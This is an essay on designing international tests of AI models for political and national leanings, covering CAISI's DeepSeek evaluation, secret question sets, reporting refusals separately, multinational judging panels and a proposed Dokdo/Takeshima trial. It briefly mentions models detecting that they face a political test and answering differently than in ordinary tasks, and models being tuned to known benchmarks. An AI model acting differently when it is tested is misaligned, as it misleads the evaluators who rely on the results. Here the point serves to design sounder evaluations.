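Countries other than the United States and China have the most to gain from international testing. Kenya or Singapore can read CAISI's scores, but CAISI's tasks include securing American leadership in AI. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Independent audits found that Chinese models lean in the same direction CAISI reported, so its result is credible. A buyer in Nairobi still has good reason to want tests in Swahili, questions about African disputes and the same scrutiny of American models.

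Sharing the work would also save money, because translating questions and checking the translations is expensive, and each member of the network could do it for its own languages. The members already share testing methods, though they also have national aims. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network alongside high-quality measurement.

States will never agree on the correct answer to every question. China would not join a test that called Taiwan a country, and Taiwan's supporters would reject one that called it a province. This disagreement rules out a universal neutrality score, but ten governments could still publish what models answer in 30 languages. A Kenyan ministry could use that information whether or not China approved of it.

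A harder problem is that a government can turn a measurement into a requirement. China's standard already has pass marks, and Russia plans to make state support depend on a test of values. An international score for "balance on Taiwan" could give a government an official-looking reason to demand that a company change true but unwelcome answers. Publishing results without a pass mark would reduce the danger, though companies might still change answers to avoid bad headlines. Refusing the question would often be the safest change for them, so a test should report refusals separately and not treat them as neutral.

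Developers can also prepare for a test if they know the questions. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured ability, not politics, but it shows how much the choice of test can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model seemed about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included unpublished questions, it performed like an American model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have chosen flattering benchmarks or trained on similar questions, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

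CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. An international political test could likewise commit to its questions in advance and keep them secret. Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair, so the organisers could publish and replace part of the set each year and have each participating country write some of the hidden questions.

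Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is a political test. Ozerov saw models do this when he forced them to choose between fixed answers. Testers can raise the same dispute in a quiz question and in an ordinary task, such as translating a shipping notice or drafting a school lesson. If the model's wording differs a lot between the two, the ordinary task better indicates what users will get.

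### Designs that need no agreed answer

A test can measure national leanings without settling which country is right, for example by swapping the countries' names in a description of the same events. Two governments then need to agree only that the events are the same, which they can do even if they disagree about every real dispute between them.

Testing for consistency across languages requires even less agreement on the right answers, because the tester only compares a model's answers with one another. But a model can be consistently one-sided. Qwen3 Max, for example, was consistent on Ko's ten questions about Taiwan because it failed all of them in both languages. Poor translation can also make a consistent model look inconsistent, so native speakers should check the questions.

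Judges from several countries can make up for this flaw, even when they disagree about what a neutral answer would be. In an invented example, panels in Ukraine, Russia and Kenya rate two models' answers about Crimea from −2 (favours Ukraine) to +2 (favours Russia), without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Panel | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | +1.2 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
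| Russia | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kenya | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The Ukrainian judges think both models favour Russia, and the Russian judges think both favour Ukraine. Yet all three panels find Model A more favourable to Russia than Model B, by the same amount, so the models can be compared even though the panels disagree about what counts as neutral. In practice the gaps would vary, and a finding that held in all three panels would be much stronger than one that held in only two. If the panels disagreed about which model was more pro-Russian, the organisers should report that disagreement instead of an average.

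Human panels are slower and cost more than an LLM judge, but an LLM judge's scores may reflect its own developer's leaning. Panelists in Russia may give the ratings they think are safe. Anonymous participation would help, and so would a second panel of Russians living abroad, though emigrants' opinions may differ from those of people who stayed.

The network could try all this on the islets of Dokdo, or Takeshima, which two of its members, South Korea and Japan, both claim. Both countries have taken part in the network's exercises. Their institutes could write the questions together in Korean, Japanese and English, asking separately who controls the islets, who claims them and who holds title. Both institutes could rate the answers alongside a panel from a third member, such as Kenya. The two governments could do this without settling who owns the islets, but they would have to agree on the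 wording of the questions and on publishing the results, including any that showed a popular model's answers favoring the other country.
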